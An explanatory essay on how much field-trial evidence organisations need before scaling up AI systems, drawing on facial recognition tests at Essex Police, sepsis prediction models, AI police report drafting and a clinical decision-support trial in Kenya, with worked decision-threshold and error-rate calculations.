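# What counts as adequate field-trial evidence before scaling up an AI deployment

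## Pilots, trials and the decision to expand

In a field trial, an organisation uses a new system in its real setting, for a limited time or at a limited scale, to learn whether to use it more widely. Police forces test cameras that match faces in a crowd this way, hospitals test software that warns of infection, and welfare agencies test programs that select claims for fraud checks. Scale-up is the decision to extend such a system from the trial setting to general use. Organisations differ widely in the evidence they want before they make that decision, even when their systems use similar artificial intelligence (AI) techniques.

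"Pilot" is a looser word for any limited first use of a system, whether or not it was designed to produce evidence. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, define piloting as implementation in a restricted area for a restricted time, and note that some pilots have no formal evaluation. For example, a hospital might install a triage program on two wards, find that staff can log in and that the program reads the patient records, and then buy it for thirty more. The hospital would know that it can install the program, but not whether patients do better without it, because nobody recorded outcomes for those patients or for similar patients elsewhere.

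### Pilots that could not have said no

*Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of pilots for the UK government, distinguishes impact pilots, which measure a policy's early effects against a control group, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver the policy. Both kinds are useful, and many pilots attempt both, but purchasers make a mistake when they treat a smooth process pilot as evidence of impact.

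Medical researchers use the word "pilot" more narrowly still. *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) defines a pilot as a small-scale run of all or part of a future randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which people, workers or places get the new treatment. Researchers treat a successful pilot of this kind as permission to start the full trial, whereas managers in public procurement often treat a successful pilot as permission to buy.

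A trial should also inform a decision that is still open. Jowell thought that a pilot is redundant if ministers have already settled the policy, and that a pilot that exposes a flaw is a success because it may have averted a larger failure. In England's Individual Budgets programme, the government committed to the policy before the trial ended. Thirteen local authorities were testing whether people who need social care do better with their own budget than with services chosen by the council. Participants were assigned at random to receive a budget or not. Less than a year in, in October 2006, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The trial continued, but local managers had to prepare for general use while explaining to the control group why they were still withholding the budgets.

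Ettelt and colleagues found four purposes mixed together in the programmes they studied: experiment, early implementation, demonstration to others, and learning how to make a policy work. These purposes rest on incompatible assumptions. An experiment makes sense only if people are unsure whether the intervention beats the status quo, whereas a demonstration site is meant to show others how well the intervention can go. One programme, on remote monitoring of patients at home, combined a randomised trial of more than 6,000 people with a government-funded network that encouraged health organisations to invest in the same technology. The researchers chose their three programmes because they had extensive independent evaluation, so the average pilot has probably been further from a real test.

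### From stored data to general use

Medical researchers have settled on a fairly standard order for testing AI systems. Developers first run the system on past cases whose outcomes they know. They then run it silently, or in "shadow mode", on live cases while staff record its outputs without acting on them. Next, a few wards or clinics use it in patient care. If the results justify it, the system goes into wide use, and monitoring continues for as long as it stays in service.

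Published frameworks for staged deployment differ in detail. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, applied a framework called SALIENT to software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SALIENT runs from definition through a retrospective study, a silent trial and a pilot trial to a "large trial/roll-out". *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, describes six stages. It adds a check on data from other places and periods, and it requires a randomised trial against ordinary guideline-based prescribing before general use. Making that trial a separate stage matters because, where a large trial and a roll-out share one stage, a hospital can go from a small pilot to general use without ever making a controlled comparison.

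Each step can reveal faults that the one before it cannot. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants from ultrasound images. On stored data the model scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 means that it always ranks an obstructed kidney above a healthy one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In silent running the score fell to 0.50, and it recovered only after the researchers found and fixed the causes. No doctor had acted on the bad predictions. But because staff do not see the outputs during silent running, it cannot show whether they will ignore the system, rely on it too heavily or change their routines around it. Only live use can show how staff will respond and whether the system brings a benefit.

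For police technology, the legal scholars Yeung and Li (2025), in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, adapt a four-phase scheme that the statistician David Spiegelhalter modelled on drug testing. The phases are laboratory tests on curated images, field tests on volunteers, closely monitored use in real settings, and monitoring after adoption. Using volunteers serves much the same purpose as silent running in hospitals, since testers know who walked past the camera and can count the faces it missed. The third phase for facial recognition specifies no comparison, whereas the third phase for a drug is a randomised comparison with the existing treatment.

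### Who uses these systems and who decides

Police forces in England and Wales are trying out AI to redact documents, analyse intelligence, assess risk and scan crowds for wanted people. These tools affect officers, suspects, victims and, with live facial recognition, everyone who walks past. Forces buy most of them locally, as the policing researcher Matt Bland explains in *Beyond Responsible AI*, so the decision to expand usually rests with the leadership of a single force, although a national checklist on responsible use increasingly governs funding and procurement. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal advisory body, wanted law enforcement agencies to test AI tools in the field before adopting them fully. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) proposes that federal agencies publish their test plans and results,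 even when they reject the tool after testing.

Clinical AI mostly reads images and predicts risk, and patients bear the consequences of its errors. A regulator decides whether a product can be sold, and a hospital or health system decides whether to buy it and extend its use. In the United States, most products reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, but not that patients benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. It links 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and 3 to a trial that judged success by outcomes such as death or serious illness. The search relied on links in the regulator's own summaries, so it may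 have missed some trials, but most devices would lack a registered trial even if the true count were ten times higher.

Welfare agencies use algorithms to calculate entitlements, score claims for the risk of fraud or error, and rank families for a social worker's attention. The people affected are often poor and cannot take their claim to another agency. Ministers, senior officials or local councils decide whether to expand these systems, often on a political timetable. Jowell observed that by the time anyone pilots a policy that began as a manifesto promise, it is often too late to adjust it.

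A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, fits this pattern badly because it has no single task or site, and the company that built it usually decides whether to expand its use. The nearest equivalent of a field trial is staged release, in which the company gives access to successively larger or less restricted groups of users, perhaps its own staff first, then invited testers, then paying customers. Some companies go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, after which anyone can keep a copy.

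### Functional performance and operational effectiveness

Yeung and Li base their account of testing on a distinction between functional performance and operational effectiveness, which applies in all of these settings. Functional performance is how well a system does its narrow task, such as matching a face to a photograph. Operational effectiveness is whether using the system achieves the purpose the organisation bought it for. For a correct match to make a street safer, an officer has to receive the alert, find the person in the crowd, check their identity, have lawful grounds for an arrest, and make one that the force would not have made anyway.

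Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an AI system should be scaled up, because it doesn't establish how useful the system will be in practice. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on stored images. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out, and nurses' work suffered. A system with low accuracy can also be useful. A camera system that misses half the wanted people who pass it may still be worth having if officers alone would have found almost none of them.

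Most of the available evidence is about accuracy, which is cheaper and quicker to measure. Of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the result that matters, as their main result. Bland, who writes that "working is not the same as helping", makes the same complaint about policing, where scrutiny has concentrated on accuracy, bias and legality.

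Yeung and Li also want whoever runs a test to state beforehand its purpose, the data that will count as evidence and the threshold for success. Otherwise the sponsor can choose the measure of success afterwards, and will often find one that makes a useless system look good. If a trial of such a system records ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Yeung and Li worry that tests without these commitments become "show trials". They cite London, where the police permanently adopted live facial recognition in January 2020 without referring to the findings of their own trials.

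An exploratory pilot can reasonably run without a threshold for success, because nobody knows the right threshold for a technology that nobody has yet used. But such a pilot does not justify expansion, since it only shows what a later test should measure.

### How much confidence a decision needs

How much evidence an organisation should require before expanding a system depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. It could expand a bad system or hold back a good one, and evidence that is adequate for one choice may be far too thin for another. Bland therefore wants stricter requirements for a facial recognition system that can get someone stopped in the street than for an assistant that answers questions about personnel policy.

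A small invented calculation makes the relation exact. An agency is considering a system that would serve for five years. If the system is good, expansion brings a gain worth £2 million a year, £10 million in all. If it is bad, expansion causes a loss *L*. Holding back brings nothing either way. Writing *p* for the probability that the system is good and *B* for the gain, expansion pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

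*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

The loss depends on how much harm a bad system does each year and how long it stays in use. The table shows how confident the agency needs to be before it expands the deployment.

| Harm done by a bad system | Agency withdraws it after one year | Agency cannot withdraw it for five years |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million a year | 2 / 12 = 17% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| £18 million a year | 18 / 28 = 64% | 90 / 100 = 90% |

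Suppose the agency starts out 50 per cent confident that a system is good, then runs a trial that good systems pass eight times in ten and bad systems twice in ten. Among 100 such systems, 40 good ones and 10 bad ones would pass, so a pass raises the agency's confidence to 80 per cent. That is enough for three of the four cases. The harmful system that the agency cannot withdraw would need a second independent pass, which would raise confidence to about 94 per cent. In the mildest case, the trial makes no difference to the decision. Even a failure leaves confidence at 20 per cent, above the 17 per cent required, so the agency might as well expand and watch closely.

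Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a similar logic for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat without further tests if it is above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only if the probability falls between the two.

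Delay costs more when *B*, the benefit of a good system, is larger. If a good system would bring £90 million instead of £10 million, the most demanding case in the table falls from 90 to 50 per cent, and each year of further trials forgoes £18 million if the system is in fact good. Supporters of rapid expansion are right that delay can do harm, but they have to show that the benefit is that large, and they cannot do so with a test of accuracy alone.

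Reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests. An agency can withdraw a system after one year, as the table supposes, only if somebody is monitoring it, notices the harm and has the authority to act. The agency also needs something to go back to, which it may not have once it has dismissed the staff who did the work before. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and withdrawing a system does not undo a wrongful arrest. The people who would suffer such an arrest may set *L* far higher than the police force buying the cameras does, and so ask for much more evidence from the same trial.

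## Accuracy tests before the system affects anyone

Before any officer acts on an alert, a police force can measure how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes. Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software scores how closely each face resembles the photographs and alerts an operator if the best score reaches a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the system produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

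Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police once said it would set its system "at 0.6 or above", a figure that came from a test of another company's algorithm.

Testers report two rates. The true-positive identification rate is how often the system recognises people on the watchlist when they walk past. The false-positive identification rate is how often people who are not on the watchlist set off an alert when they walk past. Testers need volunteers to measure the true-positive rate, because in an ordinary deployment nobody knows which people on the watchlist went by unnoticed.

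### Two tests of one system

Essex Police uses facial recognition software from Corsight at a threshold of 55. Two teams tested it at that threshold. One found that it recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have, and the other found 50.7 per cent.

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. At these deployments, 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets mingled with the public and walked past the cameras about ten times each. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on the video twice. For the first run, the watchlist held the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images. For the second, it held only the custody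 images, so any alert for a volunteer was a mistake. The software made seven such mistakes in nearly 4,000 walks, a rate of 0.17 per cent.

The laboratory's headline figure of 0.017 per cent, or 1 in 5,700, is an estimate for a watchlist a tenth as long. A longer list creates more chances of a coincidental resemblance. If *q* is the chance that a passer-by falsely matches a given photograph, the chance of a false alert from a list of *N* photographs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is very close to *Nq* when false alerts are rare. The laboratory's results put *q* at roughly 1 in 100 million. A list of 18,000 then gives the headline figure, and a list of 1,800 gives 1 in 57,000. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a review by the superintendent who authorises the deployments, reports that Essex's lists have averaged about 2,000. The true-positive rate hardly changes with the length of the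 list.

Seven false alerts are weak evidence for any of these estimates, especially since only three volunteers triggered them. The rates for each demographic group imply that one woman triggered five of the seven in her ten walks. A different set of volunteers might have triggered none, or two or three times as many.

The lower figure comes from *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. In February 2025 they had 188 actors walk past cameras that Essex Police was using from marked vans in Chelmsford. The system recognised about half of the actors on the watchlist and very rarely gave false alerts.

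### Why the results differ

The threshold does not explain the gap, since both figures are for a threshold of 55. Even at 63, the laboratory found a true-positive rate of 83 per cent. Watchlist length is also an unlikely cause, because it mainly affects false alerts.

The conditions in which the cameras captured the faces may better explain the gap between the two studies. The laboratory's volunteers walked past on bright summer days and had been told not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist held good photographs of them from the same day. The Cambridge actors walked past police vans in winter, and part of that study concerned the effect of covered faces. The laboratory's own results varied with the place and day, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. That range is only about a quarter of the gap, so something else probably contributed.

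An episode from October 2024 suggests that ordinary use is closer to the Cambridge figure. After a false alert in Southend, the force replayed the day's footage against the same watchlist with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. According to Jennings, the system had given five alerts that day, one of them false, and the replay added four that all appeared correct. At 55, the system had therefore found four of at least eight wanted people. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 reduced the true-positive rate only from 95 to 89 per cent. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but they were real targets, with whatever photographs the police held.

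ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that an independent committee advising Essex's public services on data ethics suggested that Essex Police bring both teams together to work out why their results differed. The force's later public account, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), describes both studies as showing a high level of performance and does not explain the difference. A force deciding whether to buy the system would need that explanation, because a system that finds half the wanted people who pass its cameras is much less useful than one that finds nine in ten.

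### From an error rate to a number of false alerts

Even a low false-positive rate produces false alerts when many people pass the cameras. At a rate of 0.017 per cent, a system that scans 470,000 people who are not on the watchlist will give about 470,000 × 0.00017 = 80 false alerts. The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass. The table assumes that the system recognises 89 per cent of them.

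| Wanted people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 890 | 80 | 8% |
| 100 | 89 | 80 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 80 | 90% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. At the Cambridge true-positive rate, the middle row would have 51 correct alerts, and 61 per cent of all alerts would be wrong. Critics and supporters can therefore quote very different figures for the same deployment. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that only eight of 42 matches were correct in six London trials observed by researchers. Such a low share of correct matches is possible even with a very low false-positive rate if the crowd is large and few wanted people are in it.

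Cutting the watchlist from 18,000 names to 1,800 would reduce the 80 false alerts to eight. But if the force cut names at random, it would also lose nine in ten of the correct alerts, and the share that are wrong would stay the same. Suppose that *P* people pass who are not on the list, that each person on the list has a chance *r* of passing, and that the system recognises a fraction *t* of those who do. There will be *NqP* false alerts and *Nrt* correct ones, so the share that are wrong is

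*qP* / (*qP* + *rt*).

The share doesn't depend on the length of the list, *N*. To improve it, a force has to choose people who are likely to be nearby, which raises *r*. Essex Police does this to some extent by limiting its lists for less serious offences to the town where the cameras are.

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many images are on the list. The same web page gives the likelihood of a false alert as "less than 0.2%", which is fewer than one in 500, but equates this with fewer than one in 57,000. The percentage matches the laboratory's result for a list of 180,000 images, while the one-in-57,000 ratio is its estimate for a list of 1,800.

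Essex's system has produced fewer recorded false alerts in live use than the laboratory's figures predict. In 76 deployments up to August 2025, it scanned about 2.6 million faces and gave 350 positive alerts, and the force counted four false ones. For lists of about 2,000, the laboratory's rate implies nearly 50 false alerts. The laboratory's estimate may be too high, since it depends on three people. Essex's crowds may also differ from the volunteers, and the force counts a false alert only if an operator or officer realises it is false. Millions of real passers-by are still probably a better guide to false alerts than a few thousand staged walks, although they don't show how many people on the lists the system missed.

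National police guidance suggests keeping the false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000, and Essex has adopted this threshold. The threshold is very lenient for a system used on large crowds. A force that scanned 2.6 million faces could meet it and still get about 2,600 false alerts. If it also got 350 correct ones, 88 per cent of its alerts would send officers to the wrong person.

### Differences between demographic groups

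Both teams found that the system was better at recognising Black people on the watchlist, especially men. In the Cambridge study, it recognised Black participants about ten percentage points more often than white participants, and it also recognised men more often than women. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, quote Bland as saying that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black.

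The National Physical Laboratory found rates of 94 per cent for Black men and 86 per cent for white men. It judged the variation across its six ethnicity and gender groups not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce variation at least this large about 15 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance.

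The two studies disagree less about bias than Essex Police and much of the press suggested. The laboratory found a difference in the same direction as Cambridge's. It wasn't statistically significant, but a real difference can fall short of significance in a test of a few hundred people. The laboratory's difference was smaller, at about three percentage points between all Black and all white volunteers, compared with Cambridge's ten. Some of it may also be due to more Black volunteers coming on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the system recognised everyone more easily.

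For people who are not on the list, false alerts matter more. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, none of them from white volunteers, but that is too few to establish a pattern. At 50 there were 21, and the difference between groups was significant. With the full list of 180,000, the false alert rate was 2.67 per cent for Black women and zero for white volunteers. The laboratory called a setting equitable if any significant difference would be inconsequential for the people affected, which it judged using the limit of 1 in 1,000. At 50, the system therefore passed with a list of 1,800 and failed with a list of 18,000, although Black women would face a higher rate than other groups with either list.

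In the Cambridge study, four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, in a sample that was 23.8 per cent Black. If the six matches were independent, at least four would involve Black people by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. That description seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with the force's claim that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

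### The pause and the return

Essex stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings cites both these alerts and the Cambridge findings as reasons, while the force's public statements emphasise the findings on bias. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

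The force attributed the false alerts to poor watchlist images, which fits two of the three at least partly. One image was a tiny file that the system should have rejected, and another was small and scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and it scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61, so a force relying on that test might have thought a false alert with such a high score was almost impossible.

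During the pause, the force raised the minimum size for faces on camera and on the watchlist, and Corsight reported that it had reduced the disparity in its algorithm. The Cambridge team thought the force could safely lower the threshold, but Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, thought a reduction to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile, because it would raise the true-positive rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 0.23 points.

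Taylor's figure of 0.23 corresponds to the laboratory's list of 180,000, which is about 90 times the length of a typical Essex list. For a list of 2,000, the change would mean about one extra false alert for every 39,000 people. Over the 2.6 million faces Essex had scanned, that is 66 more false alerts and six or seven more correct ones, so the advice still looks sound. But if false alerts are as rare as Essex's own record suggests, there would be only about five extra. And if a lower threshold finds as many more people as it did in the Southend replay, the Cambridge team has the better case.

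The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed using the system in April 2026. In the next 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and gave 173 alerts, which led to 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The force's own log lists one "incorrect intervention" in this period, on a day with no incorrect alerts. These results are encouraging about false alerts, but they cannot show whether the system now recognises more of the wanted people who pass or whether the disparity has shrunk. Because the settings have changed, neither earlier test quite describes the system in use.

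### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

Hospitals have had the same trouble with accuracy figures from elsewhere. Epic, a large American supplier of patient record software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis. Epic's documentation reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, partly because it occurred in just 7 per cent of stays.

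Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Retraining does not solve the problem of late predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested Epic's earlier model again at Michigan. When only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, were counted, the model did little better than guessing. Much of its apparent skill came from records that already reflected the doctors' suspicions, and a warning is of little use by then.

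### What a pass permits

An accuracy test can justify rejecting a system. If software cannot recognise cooperative volunteers in good light, or produces more false alerts than officers could check, a police force has no reason to try it on the public. Michigan's results would have been enough reason for a hospital to reject Epic's model at that threshold.

Passing an accuracy test justifies only the next stage of testing, and only for roughly the same software version, settings, cameras and population. It does not show that the system will be effective in operation. The National Physical Laboratory left out the operators who check each alert, so its test could not show how many false alerts they would catch or how many correct ones they would dismiss.

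Essex Police did much of its testing in the wrong order. It began live deployments in August 2024, relying on the supplier's figures and a two-day trial with police officers that produced no false alerts even at a threshold of 45. The Cambridge test with actors took place six months later. By the time the force paused deployments, the system had scanned 2.6 million faces, and an independent test had found that it might be missing half the people it was meant to find.

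## Measuring benefit

Once a system has passed its accuracy tests, an organisation can try it in real use to see whether it does any good. The answer depends heavily on the outcome measure, the quantity used to judge success or harm, because the same system can look excellent by one measure and useless by another. The easiest option is to ask users what they think. Counting activity, such as alerts or arrests, takes a little more work. Researchers can also measure a surrogate outcome, such as mistakes in patients' notes, or wait to see whether the patients recover.

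### Police reports and the feeling of saving time

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a large language model to draft a police report from the transcript. The officer then corrects, completes and signs the draft. When Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, Police Magazine quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, as saying that the agency had seen "an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports". KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported different figures from the same department, an average of 8 minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without, which is a saving of 65 per cent.

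According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, the criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, expected the program to save time but thought the 82 per cent figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. In *No Man’s Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by randomly assigning 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report. Across 755 reports, the researchers found no significant time saving.

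The analysis planned in advance was too imprecise to settle much by itself. It estimated an average saving of 30 minutes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48 minutes. A few reports with extremely long recorded times caused most of this uncertainty. A second analysis used the logarithm of the time, which gives such reports less weight, and its interval ran from a saving of 20 per cent to a loss of 20 per cent. Draft One might therefore save officers a little time, but nothing close to 82 per cent.

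Part of the disagreement may come from what each side timed. A police report involves a lot of data entry, such as a separate record for each witness and each piece of evidence, and Draft One leaves this to the officer. If writing the narrative takes a fifth of the time, cutting that by 82 per cent saves only 16 per cent of the total, and the Manchester trial could have missed a saving of that size. A department pays its officers for the whole report, so the total is the better measure.

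Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025). Of those who had used Draft One, 48 per cent said it saved them time. Some may have been right, since an average near zero can include gains for some officers and losses for others. But their views of the program's speed and usefulness did not differ significantly from the control group's, which suggests that the ratings reflected expectations more than experience. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News that drafting with AI takes less thought, which "feels like time savings". In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams warns police chiefs that their staff may love the program and believe it saves time even if the chiefs can't find any savings.

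Axon responded to the research by saying that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. But nobody can observe how long those reports would have taken without the program, so the total depends on an estimate of that time.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the AI report-writing program Draft One after a three-month trial because it didn't deliver the significant time savings the deputy chief had hoped for, according to the digital rights group EFF. The deputy chief found that officers lost much of the time they gained because they had to review the drafts. They also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud, since the program works only from sound.

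*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found a similar gap between opinion and records at a British police force, Hertfordshire Constabulary. It studied the first version of a tool that drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Interviewees agreed that the tool had great potential to raise productivity, though they accepted that nobody had yet proved a time saving. The force's data implied an extra 18.5 minutes of work per incident. The tool produced a draft in two or three minutes, but officers then had to check it for invented details, such as a description of the weather that the victim had never given. This evidence is weaker than Manchester's, because the evaluators relied on routine records and officers may have used the tool in harder cases.

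Impressions of quality are no more reliable than impressions of speed. Supervisors in Manchester thought Draft One had noticeably improved the reports. Adams and colleagues then gave 92 experienced supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial without revealing which ones AI had helped to write. The supervisors could not identify the AI-assisted reports, found no overall difference in quality, and approved about 22 per cent of each kind.

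The raters scored the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038), but this result is only suggestive because accuracy was one of six qualities they rated. A real difference would matter a great deal. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, points out that prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges and that juries use them to reconstruct events months later.

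Asking users what they think is still worthwhile, because a program that officers hate will probably fail whatever its other merits. A department might also decide that less tiring paperwork is worth paying for. It should then state that goal before the trial and measure fatigue, instead of promising the public more hours of patrol.

### Arrests and crime

London's Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers six of these deployments, in which only eight of 42 matches proved correct. Officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22.

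A tally of arrests does not show how much the system added, because the officers would otherwise have spent the day on other police work. Suppose a deployment leads to four arrests and the same officers would have made three on an ordinary patrol. The gain is one arrest, or none if the police would have found the fourth person at home a week later.

Some arrests have little to do with the purpose of the deployment. In London, the system flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences, which Fussey and Murray think would probably not have put them on the watchlist. A count of arrests treats these cases as successes. Arrests would also fall if the cameras deterred wanted people from coming to the area, so a low count could be a sign of success.

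Yeung and Li compare London's police trials of facial recognition with others in South Wales, Berlin and Nice from the same period. The police in Berlin and Nice looked for volunteers, so they could measure how well the software recognised faces but had no arrests to count. The police in London and South Wales looked for real suspects. None of the four forces compared crime in places with and without the cameras, so none could show whether facial recognition reduced it. London's trials were supposed to examine how useful the system was to policing, but Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for doing so.

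If a police force has more wanted people than it is willing to put on a facial recognition watchlist, it could test the cameras at modest cost by choosing at random which of the less urgent cases to list and which to leave off. Six months later, it could compare how many people it had arrested from each group. That would show whether the cameras find people whom officers would otherwise have missed. To measure the effect on crime, the force would have to deploy the cameras at randomly chosen places or on randomly chosen days and compare the number of offences with and without them. It would need many deployments, because crime on a single street varies a lot from week to week.

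### Errors in patients' notes

Medical researchers have gone further in measuring results, and two studies of one tool in Kenya show how much the choice of measure matters. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer writes it. A green mark means the model found no problem, yellow means there is advice to read, and red means there is a serious concern. The officer makes the final decision.

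*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without a tool called AI Consult. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the notes. These physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. All the officers with the tool who answered a survey thought it had improved care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other officers' patients. That difference could be due to chance.

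Errors in notes are a surrogate for patients' health, and one that is easily distorted here because the tool also affects the notes. An officer who always asks about a patient's symptoms but seldom writes down the answers will appear to make fewer errors once the tool requires a fuller record, even if the care stays the same. The largest improvement, 32 per cent, was in history-taking, where better record-keeping is hardest to distinguish from better care. Officers with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, which is harder to explain by record-keeping alone.

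The measured benefit also depended on who marked the notes. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark them, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent instead of 13.

### Whether the patients recovered

Penda's clinics then hosted a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same problem, needing emergency or more specialised care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

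The panel preferred the notes that officers wrote with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 74 per cent higher for the diagnosis and 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent).

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the direction of the result reversed. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one.

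The paper does not explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The trial randomized officers, not patients. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the patients whose officers had the tool were concentrated at clinics where treatment failed more often, the raw total would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

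| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because half of its patients attend clinic B, where failures are more common, compared with a quarter of the other patients. Differences between officers can distort the overall rate in the same way if a few busy officers have unusually many failures. The rate adjusted for these differences is therefore the better estimate. Because an adjustment can change the direction of a result, analysts should commit to the adjustment before they see the data.

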